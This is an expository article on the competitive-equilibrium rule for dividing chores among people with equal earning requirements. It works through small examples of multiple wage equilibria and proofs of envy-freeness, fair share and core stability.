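# Competitive equilibrium with equal incomes for dividing chores: fairness and efficiency

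## How equal budgets divide goods

Competitive equilibrium with equal incomes is a rule for dividing things among people who have equal claims to them and can't use money to settle their differences. Everyone receives the same amount of a notional currency, and every item has a price. The prices are set so that when everyone buys what they most want within their budget, the purchases add up to exactly what there is to share. Economists developed the rule for goods, such as family heirlooms or seats in a popular course. More recently, they and computer scientists have applied it to chores, which are divisible tasks that everyone dislikes but the group must complete in full. With chores, the notional prices become notional wages, and everyone must earn the same total. The rule has unusually clean properties for goods, and these set the standard for judging it for chores.

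### The division problem

A group of n people must divide m items without exchanging real money. There is one unit of each item, and a unit can be any amount, such as six hours of something. A bundle lists how much of each item one person gets. A division gives each person a bundle so that the amounts of every item add up to one.

The assumption that goods are divisible is less restrictive than it looks. Land can be divided by area and a holiday house by weeks. A piano cannot be split, but the chance of winning it in a draw can, so "half a piano" can mean a 50 percent chance of getting the whole one. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) show in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* that every lottery over the nᵐ ways of giving m whole items to n people corresponds to a division into fractions, and that people who weigh outcomes by their probabilities value the two equally. Under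 this reading, a division that is fair before the draw may not be fair after it.

Preferences are additive. If uᵢₐ is what a full unit of item a is worth to person i, and zᵢₐ is the amount of it that i gets, then i's utility is the sum over all items:

Uᵢ = Σₐ uᵢₐ zᵢₐ

Additive utilities ignore how the value of one good can depend on what else a person has. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, and the tenth hour in a shared studio may be worth less than the first. In *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) defend the assumption on practical grounds. They point to Spliddit, a website that computes fair divisions, where each participant spreads 1,000 points over the objects. Participants would find it hard to answer questions about how six objects combine, and hopeless with ten or more. Tens of thousands of visitors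 have used such sites knowing how the sites interpret their points.

Each person's numbers show how much they value one item relative to another, not how strongly they feel relative to other people. Someone who values two goods at 1 and 2 has the same preferences as someone who values them at 10 and 20, because both would give up two units of the first good for one unit of the second. A rule that maximized the sum of utilities would favor whoever reported the larger numbers. Under the competitive rule, multiplying all of one person's numbers by a positive constant leaves the resulting divisions unchanged, so there is no need to judge who feels more strongly.

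### Efficiency, envy-freeness and fair share

Take two people, Ruth and Tom, and two goods, a and b. Ruth values them at (1, 2) and Tom at (2, 1).

A division is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other division makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Splitting each good equally gives Ruth and Tom a utility of 1.5 each. This is inefficient because they would each have 2 if Ruth took all of b and Tom took all of a. An efficient division can be very unequal. Giving everything to Ruth is also efficient, since any change would leave her worse off.

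A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's bundle than their own. Tom envies Ruth if she gets everything, but if she gets b and he gets a, neither wants to swap. Whether Tom envies Ruth depends only on how he values her bundle relative to his own, so multiplying all his values by the same positive number doesn't change the result.

Fair share is the utility a person would get from one n-th of every item, which is 1.5 for both Ruth and Tom. A division respects fair share if it gives each person at least this much. When preferences are additive, every envy-free division respects fair share, because a person who values her own bundle at least as much as each of the others also values it at least as much as the average of all n bundles, which is one n-th of the value of all the items. The converse holds for two people but not for three. For example, if one of three people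 values three goods at (2, 3, 1) and receives only the first, she gets exactly her fair share, 2 out of 6, but envies whoever has the second.

Dividing every item equally satisfies two of the three requirements, envy-freeness and fair share, but usually fails the third, efficiency, because people with different tastes could gain by trading.

### Equal budgets and clearing prices

In *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, Varian (1974) used a market to reconcile efficiency with the absence of envy. Each person gets one unit of virtual money, which is worthless outside the exercise. A division is competitive if there are prices pₐ, adding up to n, at which every item sells, everyone spends all their money, and each person gets the best bundle they can afford, meaning one that maximizes Uᵢ among all bundles that cost at most 1. Computer scientists call this setting, with budgets of any size, a Fisher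 market, after the economist Irving Fisher, who described it in 1891.

With additive preferences, each person buys only the items that give them the most value per unit of money, uᵢₐ/pₐ.

Suppose both goods cost 1. Ruth gets a value of 1 per unit of money from a and 2 from b, so she spends everything on b and can afford exactly the one unit there is. Tom gets 2 from a and 1 from b, so he buys a. Both goods sell out, and the utilities are (2, 2). Prices of 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b would not work, because both people would spend everything on b. Ruth would still prefer it, and Tom would now get 2 per unit of money from b and only about 1.33 from a. Together they would demand four units of b and none of a.

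Agents share a good when their tastes are closer together. Let Ruth value the goods at (1, 3) and Tom at (1, 2), so that both prefer b. The equilibrium prices are 2/3 for a and 4/3 for b. Ruth spends her whole budget on three quarters of b. Tom gets 1.5 units of utility per unit of money from either good, so he is willing to buy all of a and the last quarter of b. Ruth's utility is 2.25 and Tom's is 1.5, against fair shares of 2 and 1.5, so Tom gets exactly his fair share. The egalitarian rule, which here gives both agents the same fraction of their utility from all the goods, would give each of them strictly more than their fair share.

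The outcome is always envy-free because everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices. Tom could have bought Ruth's bundle but chose his own. Each person also gets at least their fair share, because all the goods together cost n, so anyone could have spent their budget of 1 on one n-th of every item.

The division is also efficient. Suppose another division made Ruth better off and nobody worse off. Her new bundle must cost more than 1, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least 1, because a cheaper one that was just as good would have left them money to buy more of something they like. The new bundles together therefore cost more than n. But they contain the same items as before, which cost n in total, so no such division exists.

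Heirlooms are only one proposed use. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy (2019), in *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores*, mention cloud computing, rent division and university course assignment. *PDHCG* (2025), a paper on computing equilibria at very large scale, lists recommendation systems and donation matching among the applications of Fisher markets.

### The Eisenberg–Gale theorem

For additive preferences over goods, the competitive divisions are exactly those that maximize the Nash product, the product of everyone's utilities, U₁ × U₂ × … × Uₙ. This theorem, which goes back to Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale in 1959, settles how to find the prices and whether there is only one set of them, which the definition leaves open.

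In the first example, the equilibrium has a Nash product of 2 × 2 = 4. The equal split has a product of 2.25, and any division that leaves someone with nothing has a product of zero. If Ruth keeps b and also takes a fraction s of a, the product is (2 + s)(2 − 2s), which is less than 4 for any s above zero.

This is an outline of the proof, which *Matching Markets* (Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria, 2021) gives in full for budgets of any size. Maximizing the product of the Uᵢ is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms, Σᵢ log Uᵢ. Moving a tiny amount ε of item a from person i to person j lowers log Uᵢ by about ε·uᵢₐ/Uᵢ and raises log Uⱼ by about ε·uⱼₐ/Uⱼ. At a maximum, no such move can increase the sum, so anyone who holds some of item a must have the highest ratio uᵢₐ/Uᵢ for it in the group.

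Now let the price pₐ be that highest ratio. Two things follow:

- **Everyone spends exactly 1.** For each item that person i holds, the cost pₐzᵢₐ equals uᵢₐzᵢₐ/Uᵢ. Summed over items, this is Uᵢ/Uᵢ = 1.
- **Nobody could have spent it better.** Since pₐ is at least uᵢₐ/Uᵢ, no item offers person i more than Uᵢ per unit of money, and the items that i holds offer exactly Uᵢ.

So the maximizing division, with these prices, is a competitive equilibrium. Conversely, any equilibrium satisfies the same conditions on the ratios. A division that satisfies them maximizes the sum of logarithms over all divisions, because the sum is a concave function (it curves downwards, so it has no separate local peaks). Bogomolnaia and colleagues also use the comparison of ratios as a test, since it identifies a competitive division without using prices.

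A division is proportionally fair if no switch to another division would raise people's utilities on average, with each person's change measured as a percentage of their current utility. Cookson and colleagues state that, for additive goods, the proportionally fair divisions are the same as the competitive ones and the ones that maximize the Nash product. In the first example, switching from the equilibrium to the equal split would lower Ruth's and Tom's utilities by 25 percent each. Giving everything to Ruth would raise her utility by 50 percent and lower Tom's by 100 percent.

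The theorem replaces the search for market prices with a maximization problem in which every local maximum is global, and most of the rule's good properties follow from this. Each person gets the same utility in every equilibrium, because if two divisions with different utilities both maximized the product, a division halfway between them would have a larger product, which is impossible. The prices are also unique, because each is a ratio uᵢₐ/Uᵢ and Uᵢ is already fixed. The bundles can differ between equilibria. For example, if Ruth and Tom both valued the goods at (1, 1), any split that gave each of them one unit in total would be an equilibrium, and both would be indifferent among these splits.

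Megiddo and Vazirani (2007), in *Continuity Properties of Equilibrium Prices and Allocations in Linear Fisher Markets*, also proved that the equilibrium prices are a continuous function of the budgets and reported values. Without continuity, they note, small errors in measuring those inputs could lead to entirely different predictions. This matters when the inputs are points that someone typed into a website. Bundles can still change abruptly. In the example with identical tastes, raising Ruth's value for a from 1 to 1.01 rules out all the earlier splits except the one that gives a to her and b to Tom. But the utilities, which are what people care about, move only from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1). Increasing the supply of any good never leaves anyone worse off under the rule.

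The equilibrium can be computed quickly. Standard iterative optimization methods approximate it, and other methods find it exactly. Xu and colleagues describe an exact method by Devanur, Papadimitriou, Saberi and Vazirani that works like an ascending auction. It starts with prices so low that every good sells out and buyers have money left over. It then raises the prices of goods whose buyers still have money, and freezes the prices of any set of goods once their total price equals all the money of the people who want them. A later algorithm by James Orlin needs on the order of (n + m)⁴ log(n + m) arithmetic operations, which depends only on how many people and goods there are, not on the size of the numbers people report.

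The theorem does not require additive utilities. In *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) note that it covers any concave utilities for which doubling a bundle doubles its utility, a class that includes most of the utilities economists use in empirical work. They call the theorem "arguably the most compelling practical vindication of the competitive approach" to dividing goods. For more general preferences, however, the link with the Nash product no longer holds, and uniqueness, continuity and easy computation are lost as well.

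### When the items are unwanted

Groups often have to divide work or nuisances. Families split housework, colleagues split teaching loads and job shifts, cities decide where to put noxious facilities, and managers distribute staff cuts among their units. Research on fair division long neglected such cases, as Brânzei and Sandomirskiy remark, perhaps because they look like dividing goods with the signs reversed.

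Bogomolnaia and colleagues explain why dividing chores can't be reduced to dividing goods by treating exemptions from chores as the goods. Someone who does a quarter of the dishes is excused from three quarters of them, and people with equal budgets could buy such exemptions at market prices. Among three flatmates, there are two units of exemption from the dishes to hand out, since one unit of dishes still needs doing, but no flatmate can use more than one. If the price is low, someone who hates the dishes might want to buy one and a half units, which is meaningless. The rule for goods doesn't limit how much of a good a person may demand, and its proofs do not allow for such a limit.

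*Competitive Equilibrium in Labor Economies through the Lens of Goods and Chores* (Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts markets for goods, which have a single set of equilibrium prices, with markets for chores, where several sets can clear the market and may lie in separate clusters with no path of equilibria between them. The arguments for efficiency, envy-freeness and fair share used only budgets and prices, not the Nash product, so whether these properties also hold for chores is a separate question.

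## The equilibrium for chores: wages and equal earnings

Under the competitive rule for chores, people act as workers instead of buyers. Each person chooses the least unpleasant work that earns the required total, and wages are in equilibrium when these choices add up to exactly the work available.

### The definition

The notation carries over from goods, except that uᵢₐ now measures how unpleasant a full unit of chore a is to person i. The total Uᵢ = Σₐ uᵢₐ zᵢₐ is i's disutility, which i wants to keep low. Bogomolnaia and colleagues call a division of chores competitive if there are wages pₐ ≥ 0, adding up to n, at which each person's bundle solves this problem:

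minimize Σₐ uᵢₐ yₐ over all bundles y ≥ 0 with Σₐ pₐ yₐ ≥ 1

The bundles must also cover every chore in full. At least one such division always exists. The definition has one more condition, which matters only when somebody doesn't mind a chore at all. Until that case comes up below, we assume everyone dislikes every chore.

The bundles y that a person compares may contain more than one unit of a chore, even though there is only one unit to do. People choose as if the supply of work were unlimited, much as shoppers ignore how much stock a shop has. Equilibrium wages make these choices match the work available.

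Requiring everyone to earn 1 corresponds to making everyone equally responsible for the chores at the start. *Competitive Equilibrium with Chores* (2022) treats this rule as a special case of an exchange model, in which people start out with chores of their own and must earn enough to pay others to do them. Suppose each of the n people starts with 1/n of every chore. The wages for all the chores total n, so each person must earn exactly 1 to pay others to do their share.

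Kroer, Mehta and Nan (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores*, allow each person to have a different earning requirement Bᵢ, which would suit a household where one member works longer hours outside the home. They show that nobody earns more than their requirement. Anyone earning more could do slightly less of every chore, still earn enough, and be better off. Since each person earns exactly Bᵢ and all the work gets done, the wages must add up to the sum of the requirements, which is n when each requirement is 1. Every wage must also be positive, because nobody would do an unpleasant chore for nothing. Setting the requirement to 1 is only a choice of unit, since doubling all the requirements and all the wages leaves the divisions unchanged.

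Some papers state the same rule with negative prices. In their work on mixtures of goods and chores, Bogomolnaia and colleagues give a chore the price −pₐ and each person a budget of −1. Multiplying the budget constraint by −1 shows that spending at most −1 means earning at least 1. Minimizing disutility likewise becomes maximizing a negative utility. This form lets a single definition cover both goods and chores, but wages are easier to follow when there are only chores.

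### Which chores people choose

Each person compares chores by their disutility per unit of wage, uᵢₐ/pₐ. Suppose this ratio is 3 for the dishes and 2 for the vacuuming. Someone who earns a small amount ε less from the dishes and ε more from the vacuuming saves 3ε of disutility and takes on 2ε. This switch reduces their total disutility and is possible as long as their bundle includes any dishes. An optimal bundle therefore contains only chores with the lowest ratio, and if several chores tie for lowest, any mix of them that earns 1 is equally good. Equivalently, Kroer and colleagues state that people earn only from the chores that pay the most per unit of disutility.

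This mirrors the rule for goods, where people buy only what gives them the most value per unit of money. When a good's price rises, demand for it falls because some buyers switch to other goods and the rest can afford less. But when a chore's wage rises, it may attract new people, while anyone who was already doing only that chore does less of it, because 1/pₐ units are enough to earn 1. Because these two effects oppose each other, more than one set of wages can clear the market.

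### Three equilibria for two people

This example reuses the numbers from the first goods example as disutilities. Ruth's are (1, 2) and Tom's are (2, 1), so Ruth finds chore b twice as unpleasant as chore a, and Tom finds a twice as unpleasant as b. Doing half of everything would give each of them a disutility of 1.5, which is their fair share.

Suppose first that both chores pay 1. Ruth's disutility per unit of wage is 1 for a and 2 for b, so she does a. Tom's is 2 for a and 1 for b, so he does b. Each does one full unit, earns 1 and has a disutility of 1, and all the work gets done.

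Now suppose a pays 4/3 and b pays 2/3. Ruth's ratios are 1 ÷ 4/3 = 3/4 for a and 2 ÷ 2/3 = 3 for b, so she does only a. Doing three quarters of it earns her 3/4 × 4/3 = 1, and she stops there with a disutility of 3/4. Tom's ratios are 2 ÷ 4/3 = 3/2 for a and 1 ÷ 2/3 = 3/2 for b, so he will do any mix of the two. Doing all of b and the remaining quarter of a earns him 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, with a disutility of 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. This is also an equilibrium.

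The example is symmetric, so exchanging the two people and the two chores gives a third equilibrium. At wages of 2/3 for a and 4/3 for b, Tom does three quarters of b and earns 1. Ruth's ratio is 3/2 for both chores. She does all of a and a quarter of b, and earns 2/3 + 1/3 = 1.

| Wages (a, b) | Ruth does | Tom does | Disutilities (Ruth, Tom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | all of a | all of b | (1, 1) |
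| (4/3, 2/3) | 3/4 of a | 1/4 of a, all of b | (3/4, 3/2) |
| (2/3, 4/3) | all of a, 1/4 of b | 3/4 of b | (3/2, 3/4) |

No other wages give an equilibrium. If a pays more than twice as much as b, both people want to do only a, and nobody does b. If a pays less than half as much as b, nobody does a. Between these limits, Ruth does all of a and Tom does all of b. Each must earn 1 from one unit of work, so both wages must be 1. At each limit, one person is indifferent between the chores, and each limit gives one of the other two equilibria.

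With goods, the same numbers gave only one outcome. Here, Ruth's disutility is twice as high in the third equilibrium as in the second, although tastes are the same. In the second, Tom is no better off than under an equal split, and Ruth gets the whole benefit of dividing the work according to taste. Bogomolnaia and colleagues describe the same pattern in their simplest example of several equilibria, where the person who does better at one extreme does worse at the other. Larger problems can have many more equilibria.

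### A test without wages

To decide whether a division is competitive, there is no need to search for wages. Everyone's total disutility must be positive, and the division must meet this condition:

if person i does some of chore a, then uᵢₐ/Uᵢ ≤ uⱼₐ/Uⱼ for every person j

Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that this test picks out exactly the competitive divisions. The test for goods is the same with the inequality reversed.

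The condition follows from the way people choose. In an equilibrium, every chore that person i does has the same disutility per unit of wage, and i earns 1 in total. That common ratio must therefore equal i's whole disutility, Uᵢ. In the second equilibrium above, for example, Tom's ratio is 3/2 for both chores and so is his disutility. If i does some of a, then uᵢₐ/pₐ = Uᵢ, which rearranges to

pₐ = uᵢₐ/Uᵢ

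Person j does only chores with the lowest ratio for j, so uⱼₐ/pₐ ≥ Uⱼ, or pₐ ≤ uⱼₐ/Uⱼ. Combining the two gives the test.

The converse also holds. Given a division that passes the test, we can set each wage to pₐ = uᵢₐ/Uᵢ, where i is anyone who does some of a. If two people share a chore, their ratios must be equal, so both give the same wage. Person i then earns Σₐ pₐzᵢₐ = Σₐ uᵢₐzᵢₐ/Uᵢ = Uᵢ/Uᵢ = 1. Since pₐ ≤ uⱼₐ/Uⱼ for everyone, person j incurs at least Uⱼ of disutility to earn 1, whichever chores j picks, so nobody can improve on their own bundle. A competitive division therefore has only one set of wages, even though a problem may have several competitive divisions.

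For Ruth and Tom, the test turns the search for an equilibrium into a short equation. Suppose Tom does all of b and a fraction x of a, and Ruth does the rest of a. Her disutility is 1 − x and his is 1 + 2x. If they share a, their ratios for it must be equal:

1/(1 − x) = 2/(1 + 2x)

The only solution is x = 1/4. The wage of a is then 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3, and the wage of b, which only Tom does, is 1 ÷ 3/2 = 2/3. A smaller positive x fails because Tom would do some of a even though his ratio for it is higher than Ruth's. A larger x fails because Ruth would have the higher ratio if she still did any of a. The division in which each does one whole chore (x = 0) also passes, because only Ruth does a and her ratio of 1 is below Tom's ratio of 2.

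With goods, an item goes to whoever has the highest ratio of its value to their total utility, which favors people who have little so far because their totals are small. With chores, the inequality is reversed, so the work goes to whoever has the lowest ratio of its disutility to their total disutility, and a heavy burden lowers a person's ratios. An unequal division of chores can therefore sustain itself in a way that an unequal division of goods can't. For example, when Tom does only b, his ratio for a full unit of a is 2 and Ruth's is 1. If he also does a quarter of a, both ratios are 4/3, and the test allows them to share a.

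### Chores that someone does not mind

The definition needs its extra condition when some people don't mind a chore that others dislike. If uᵢₐ = 0 for at least one person, the wage pₐ must be zero.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that the division can be inefficient without it. Suppose Ruth's disutilities for chores a and b are (2, 1) and Tom's are (0, 1), so Tom doesn't mind a. At wages of 4/3 for a and 2/3 for b, Tom can earn the required 1 by doing three quarters of a, and he has no reason to do more. Ruth's ratio of disutility to wage is 3/2 for both chores, so she is willing to do all of b and the last quarter of a. Everyone is choosing optimally and all the work gets done, but the division is inefficient because Tom could do the rest of a with no disutility, which would reduce Ruth's from 1.5 to 1.

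The waste comes from paying Tom for work he doesn't mind doing. If chore a pays nothing, Ruth won't do any of it, so Tom must do it all. Chore b then pays 2, and each of them earns 1 by doing half of it. Both end up with a disutility of 0.5, and the division is efficient.

The condition also removes an efficient division. At wages of (1, 1), Ruth does b and Tom does a, with disutilities of 1 and 0. The authors acknowledge that they could have kept efficient solutions of this kind, but they say that doing so would add technical complications without revealing anything new about the limits of the rule. Their choice raises Tom's disutility from 0 to 0.5, exactly his fair share. It also makes a rate of zero a special case. If Tom disliked a at a rate of 0.01, there would be an equilibrium close to each of the three solutions, and all three equilibria would be efficient. Kroer and colleagues avoid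 the issue by assuming that every rate is positive.

In the version with negative prices, the condition is that people must choose a bundle that costs the least among those they like equally well. If chore a had a negative price, Tom could keep adding more of it at no disutility, and his spending would fall without limit. No bundle would be the cheapest, so the price of a has to be zero.

At least one chore must be unpleasant to everyone, or all the wages would be zero and nobody could earn 1. This condition excludes only problems that need no rule, because each chore can go to someone who doesn't mind it, leaving everybody with a disutility of zero.

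The wage-free test already includes the condition. If someone doesn't mind chore a, their ratio for it is zero, so only people whose ratio is also zero may do it. The two solutions that the condition removes both fail the test because Tom's total disutility is zero.

### Are chores just goods in disguise?

Exemptions from chores can be priced like goods. Each person earns 1 out of total wages of n and leaves work worth n − 1 to others, so each has a budget of n − 1 to spend on exemptions. But as the flatmates' dishes showed, nobody can use more than one of the n − 1 units of exemption from a chore.

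This limit matters even with only two people, when there is just one unit of each exemption. Ruth and Tom have a budget of 1 each. An exemption from b is worth 2 to Ruth and an exemption from a is worth 1, while for Tom the values are reversed. These are the numbers from the first goods example, whose only equilibrium had prices of (1, 1). At those prices, Ruth buys the exemption from b and does a, while Tom buys the exemption from a and does b. If the translation preserved everything, this would be the only equilibrium for the chores as well.

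At prices of 4/3 for an exemption from a and 2/3 for one from b, Ruth gets a value of 3 per unit of money from b-exemptions and 3/4 from a-exemptions. She buys one unit of exemption from b for 2/3. This exempts her from all of b, so more would be useless to her, and she spends the remaining 1/3 on a quarter unit of exemption from a. Tom gets 3/2 per unit of money from either exemption and is content to spend his budget on the other three quarters of the exemption from a. The market clears, with Ruth doing three quarters of a and Tom doing the rest of the work. This is the second equilibrium from the table, and it depends on the limit on Ruth's demand. If exemptions were ordinary goods, she would spend her whole budget on one and a half units of exemption from b, which is more than there is, and the market would not clear. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that limits on individual consumption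 are well known for enlarging the set of equilibria, sometimes considerably.

Adding the limit to the theory of goods still doesn't reproduce the rule for chores. At prices of 1.2 for a and 0.8 for b, Ruth buys the whole exemption from b and a sixth of the exemption from a, and Tom buys the other five sixths. This market clears too, as it does at every pair of prices between (2/3, 4/3) and (4/3, 2/3) that adds up to 2, so there is a continuous range of equilibria instead of three. The chore definition excludes the extra ones. At wages of 1.2 and 0.8, Tom would rather do one and a quarter units of b than one unit of b and a sixth of a, and the definition allows that option. In terms of exemptions, he would hold minus a quarter of a unit of exemption from b. An exact translation therefore has to cap each person's holding at one unit and also allow it to fall below zero, and the theory of goods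 does neither.

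## Fairness: envy, fair share and groups that might break away

Dividing chores can't be restated as a problem of dividing goods, so the fairness guarantees for goods need new proofs for chores. The proofs are short and share one step. Anyone could have chosen any bundle that earns the required amount at the equilibrium wages, so nobody finds such a bundle less unpleasant than their own.

### Envy-freeness

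Tom and Ruth face the same wages, so Ruth's bundle would earn Tom 1, the same as it earns her. Tom chose the bundle he dislikes least among those that earn at least 1, so his own is no worse for him than hers.

This argument depends mainly on the equal earning requirement. If Ruth had to earn only half as much as Tom, her bundle would not meet his requirement, and he might well prefer it to his own.

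*Competitive Equilibrium in Labor Economies* (Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues, 2026) states the envy-freeness result for any disutility function, so it covers people who find the fifth hour of a job worse than the first, or who hate switching between tasks. The result also holds for chores that can't be divided, because the proof for whole items in *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) doesn't use the sign of the prices or budgets. However, an equilibrium may not exist for whole chores. If there are fewer chores than people, somebody does nothing and earns nothing, whatever the wages. Adding dummy chores that nobody minds removes this obstacle, but the 2017 paper then has a positive existence result only for two people and a negative one for three.

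Envy-freeness permits large differences in how much people gain. In the running example, at wages of 4/3 for a and 2/3 for b, Ruth's bundle would give Tom a disutility of 3/2, the same as his own bundle, so he is indifferent between the two. Tom's bundle would give Ruth a disutility of 9/4, three times that of her own.

### Fair share

All the chores together pay n, so one n-th of every chore pays exactly 1. Anyone could have chosen this bundle, so nobody's disutility exceeds their fair share. This argument depends on the earning requirements adding up to the total wages. If each person had to earn more than one n-th of the total, an equal part of the work would not pay enough.

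With additive disutility, fair share also follows from envy-freeness, as it does for goods. For two people, the requirements are equivalent. Their bundles make up all the chores, so Tom finds his no worse than Ruth's exactly when it gives him at most half the disutility he would get from doing all the chores. With three or more people, envy-freeness is stronger.

The wage argument is still useful because it does not need additivity. Suppose two flatmates both tire as they work, so that doing x of the dishes and y of the vacuuming gives each a disutility of x² + y². If each does one whole chore, both have a disutility of 1 and neither envies the other. But if each did half of both chores, their disutility would be only 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so this envy-free division is worse for both than an equal split. This can't happen in equilibrium, because half of every chore always earns the required income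 of 1, so each flatmate could choose it instead. At wages of (1, 1), both flatmates choose half of each chore.

When disutility is not additive, fair share can be defined in two ways. So far it has meant the disutility of doing one n-th of the pile. Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues use one n-th of the disutility of doing the whole pile, which for the flatmates is half of 2, or 1. They prove that nobody's disutility in equilibrium exceeds this share if disutility is convex, meaning roughly that each extra hour is at least as unpleasant as the one before.

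Convexity matters when getting started is the worst part of a job. Suppose two people must share a single chore, and doing x of it has a disutility of √x for each. The chore pays 2 and incomes are equal, so each person does half, with a disutility of about 0.71. This equals the disutility of half the pile, but it is more than 0.5, which is half the disutility of the whole pile.

### Equal treatment of equals

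Two people with the same disutilities choose from the same set of bundles and rank them in the same way, so the lowest disutility they can reach is the same. Their bundles may still differ. For example, if both have disutilities of (1, 1) for chores a and b, one may do all of a and the other all of b.

Equal treatment applies only to people with identical tastes. Ruth's and Tom's tastes are mirror images, and the equilibrium at wages of 4/3 and 2/3 favors Ruth. The rule as a whole favors neither, because it also selects the equilibrium with their positions reversed. But a group has to carry out one division, and if it picks either of these two, one person does twice as well as the other even though nothing in their tastes justifies the difference.

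### Groups that might break away

A division could satisfy each individual and still give a group a reason to leave together. Suppose any k of the n people may withdraw if they take on k/n of every chore, which they can share among themselves as they like. A division is in the weak core from equal split if no group can make all its members strictly better off by withdrawing.

Envy-freeness alone does not prevent such a withdrawal. Suppose Ruth and Tom share chores a and b with a third person, and each does a third of both chores. Nobody envies anybody, and Ruth and Tom each have a disutility of 1. If Ruth and Tom left with two thirds of each chore, Ruth could do all of the pair's share of a and Tom all of their share of b, and each would have a disutility of 2/3.

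Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that competitive divisions are always in the weak core. The proof adds up wages:

1. Suppose k people could leave and all be strictly better off.
2. At the equilibrium wages, each member's new bundle must earn less than 1. Otherwise that person could have chosen it in the first place.
3. The new bundles together therefore earn less than k.
4. But they contain k/n of every chore, and all the chores together pay n, so they earn exactly k. This is a contradiction.

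For a group of one, this is the proof of fair share, and for the whole group of n, it shows that no other division is strictly better for everyone. The argument depends on a group's part of the work paying exactly what its members must earn in total, which is k.

A stronger version of the core also rules out withdrawals that help at least one member and hurt none. The competitive rule can fail this test when people disagree about whether an item is good or bad. In the paper's example, three people divide one unit of a single item. Two of them get a utility of 1 from a full unit, and the third gets −1. The competitive division gives half each to the two who like it, for utilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If one of these two leaves with the person who dislikes the item, the pair is entitled to two thirds of it. The one who likes it takes the whole share and gets 2/3 instead of 1/2, while the other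 still gets 0. The competitive division is still in the weak core because the second member of the breakaway group gains nothing.

In *Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016) trace the failure to the equal split, which gives people resources they have no use for. They raise the problem only for cases where the desirable items outweigh the undesirable ones, and the item in the example is not a chore in the sense used here.

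If everyone dislikes every chore, a small change to step 2 proves the stronger version too. A member who is no worse off after leaving earns at most 1 from the new bundle. Otherwise, that person could have done slightly less of every chore in it, still earned at least 1, and been strictly better off than in the equilibrium. Any member who is strictly better off earns less than 1, as before, so the group's total is below k, which is impossible.

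### When fair share is all a person gets

An equal split is often wasteful, but replacing it with a competitive division does not guarantee that everyone gains. In the running example, Tom's disutility at wages of 4/3 and 2/3 is 3/2, exactly his fair share, although another division would give him and Ruth a disutility of 1 each.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues say a rule satisfies strict fair share if it makes everyone strictly better off than the equal split whenever the equal split is inefficient. They show that the egalitarian rule has this property, but the competitive rule lacks it for both goods and chores.

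Choosing a different equilibrium does not always solve this problem, because there may be only one. If the numbers from the goods example with similar tastes are read as disutilities, (1, 3) for Ruth and (1, 2) for Tom, the only equilibrium wages are 1/2 for a and 3/2 for b. Ruth does all of a and a third of b, with a disutility of 2, exactly her fair share. Tom does the rest of b, with a disutility of 4/3 against a fair share of 3/2. If Ruth did 30 percent of b instead of a third, her disutility would be 1.9 and Tom's would be 1.4, both strictly below their fair shares, but no wages support that division.

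A person does no better than their fair share exactly when the wages are proportional to their own disutilities. With proportional wages, every chore gives this person the same disutility per unit of wage, so all bundles that earn 1 are equally unpleasant, including the equal split. Conversely, if the equal split is as good as the person's own bundle, it is one of their best choices. A best choice contains only chores with the lowest ratio of disutility to wage, and the equal split contains every chore, so all the ratios must be the same. In the example just given, the wages of (1/2, 3/2) are proportional to Ruth's disutilities of (1, 3), so she gains nothing over the equal split.

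This can be hard on people who are flexible. In an example by the same authors with four people and three chores, each of the first three people has a different preferred chore, with a disutility of 1, and a disutility of 3 for each of the other two. The fourth person has a disutility of 1 for every chore. In one equilibrium, every chore pays 4/3. Each specialist does three quarters of their preferred chore and has a disutility of 3/4, far below their fair share of 7/4. The fourth person does a quarter of every chore, the same as in an equal split. The flexible person does better in other equilibria of the same problem.

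The protection fair share offers depends on how bad an equal split would be. Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods*, generalize the running example by changing the disutility of the chore each person dislikes more from 2 to L and keeping the other at 1. There are again three equilibria. In one, each person does the chore they mind less, and both have a disutility of 1. In each of the other two, one person has a disutility of (L + 1)/2 and the other has a disutility of (L + 1)/(2L).

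With L = 99, these last two figures are 50 and about 0.51. The person with a disutility of 50 does almost half of a chore that they find 99 times as unpleasant as the other one. Yet this division is efficient and envy-free, and it respects fair share because an equal split would also give that person a disutility of 50. The authors regard the equilibrium with disutilities of (1, 1) as clearly fairer, and it is hard to disagree, but the guarantees proved so far give a group no reason to choose it.

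The two lopsided equilibria are as unequal as the fairness tests allow. In the running example, if Tom does a fraction x of a in an efficient division, he also does all of b, and his disutility is 1 + 2x. He envies Ruth when this exceeds 3/2, which happens when x exceeds 1/4. In the equilibrium with wages of 4/3 and 2/3, x is exactly 1/4.

### Unequal duties

Sometimes the aim is to divide the work unequally. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy give the example of a full-time and a half-time worker, whose earning requirements could be 1 and 0.5. With unequal requirements, plain envy is not a sensible complaint, because the full-time worker may well prefer the half-time worker's smaller bundle but would not earn enough by doing it.

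The appropriate comparison adjusts for duty. Write Bᵢ for person i's earning requirement and Uᵢ(zⱼ) for the disutility that i would have from j's bundle. A division of chores is weighted envy-free if, for every pair of people,

Uᵢ(zᵢ)/Bᵢ ≤ Uᵢ(zⱼ)/Bⱼ

In words, nobody thinks that someone else's bundle has less disutility per unit of duty than their own. The proof scales j's bundle by Bᵢ/Bⱼ. Since j's bundle earns Bⱼ, the scaled bundle earns Bᵢ, so i could have chosen it instead. With additive disutility, i's disutility from the scaled bundle is (Bᵢ/Bⱼ) × Uᵢ(zⱼ), which can't be less than Uᵢ(zᵢ). Dividing by Bᵢ gives the inequality.

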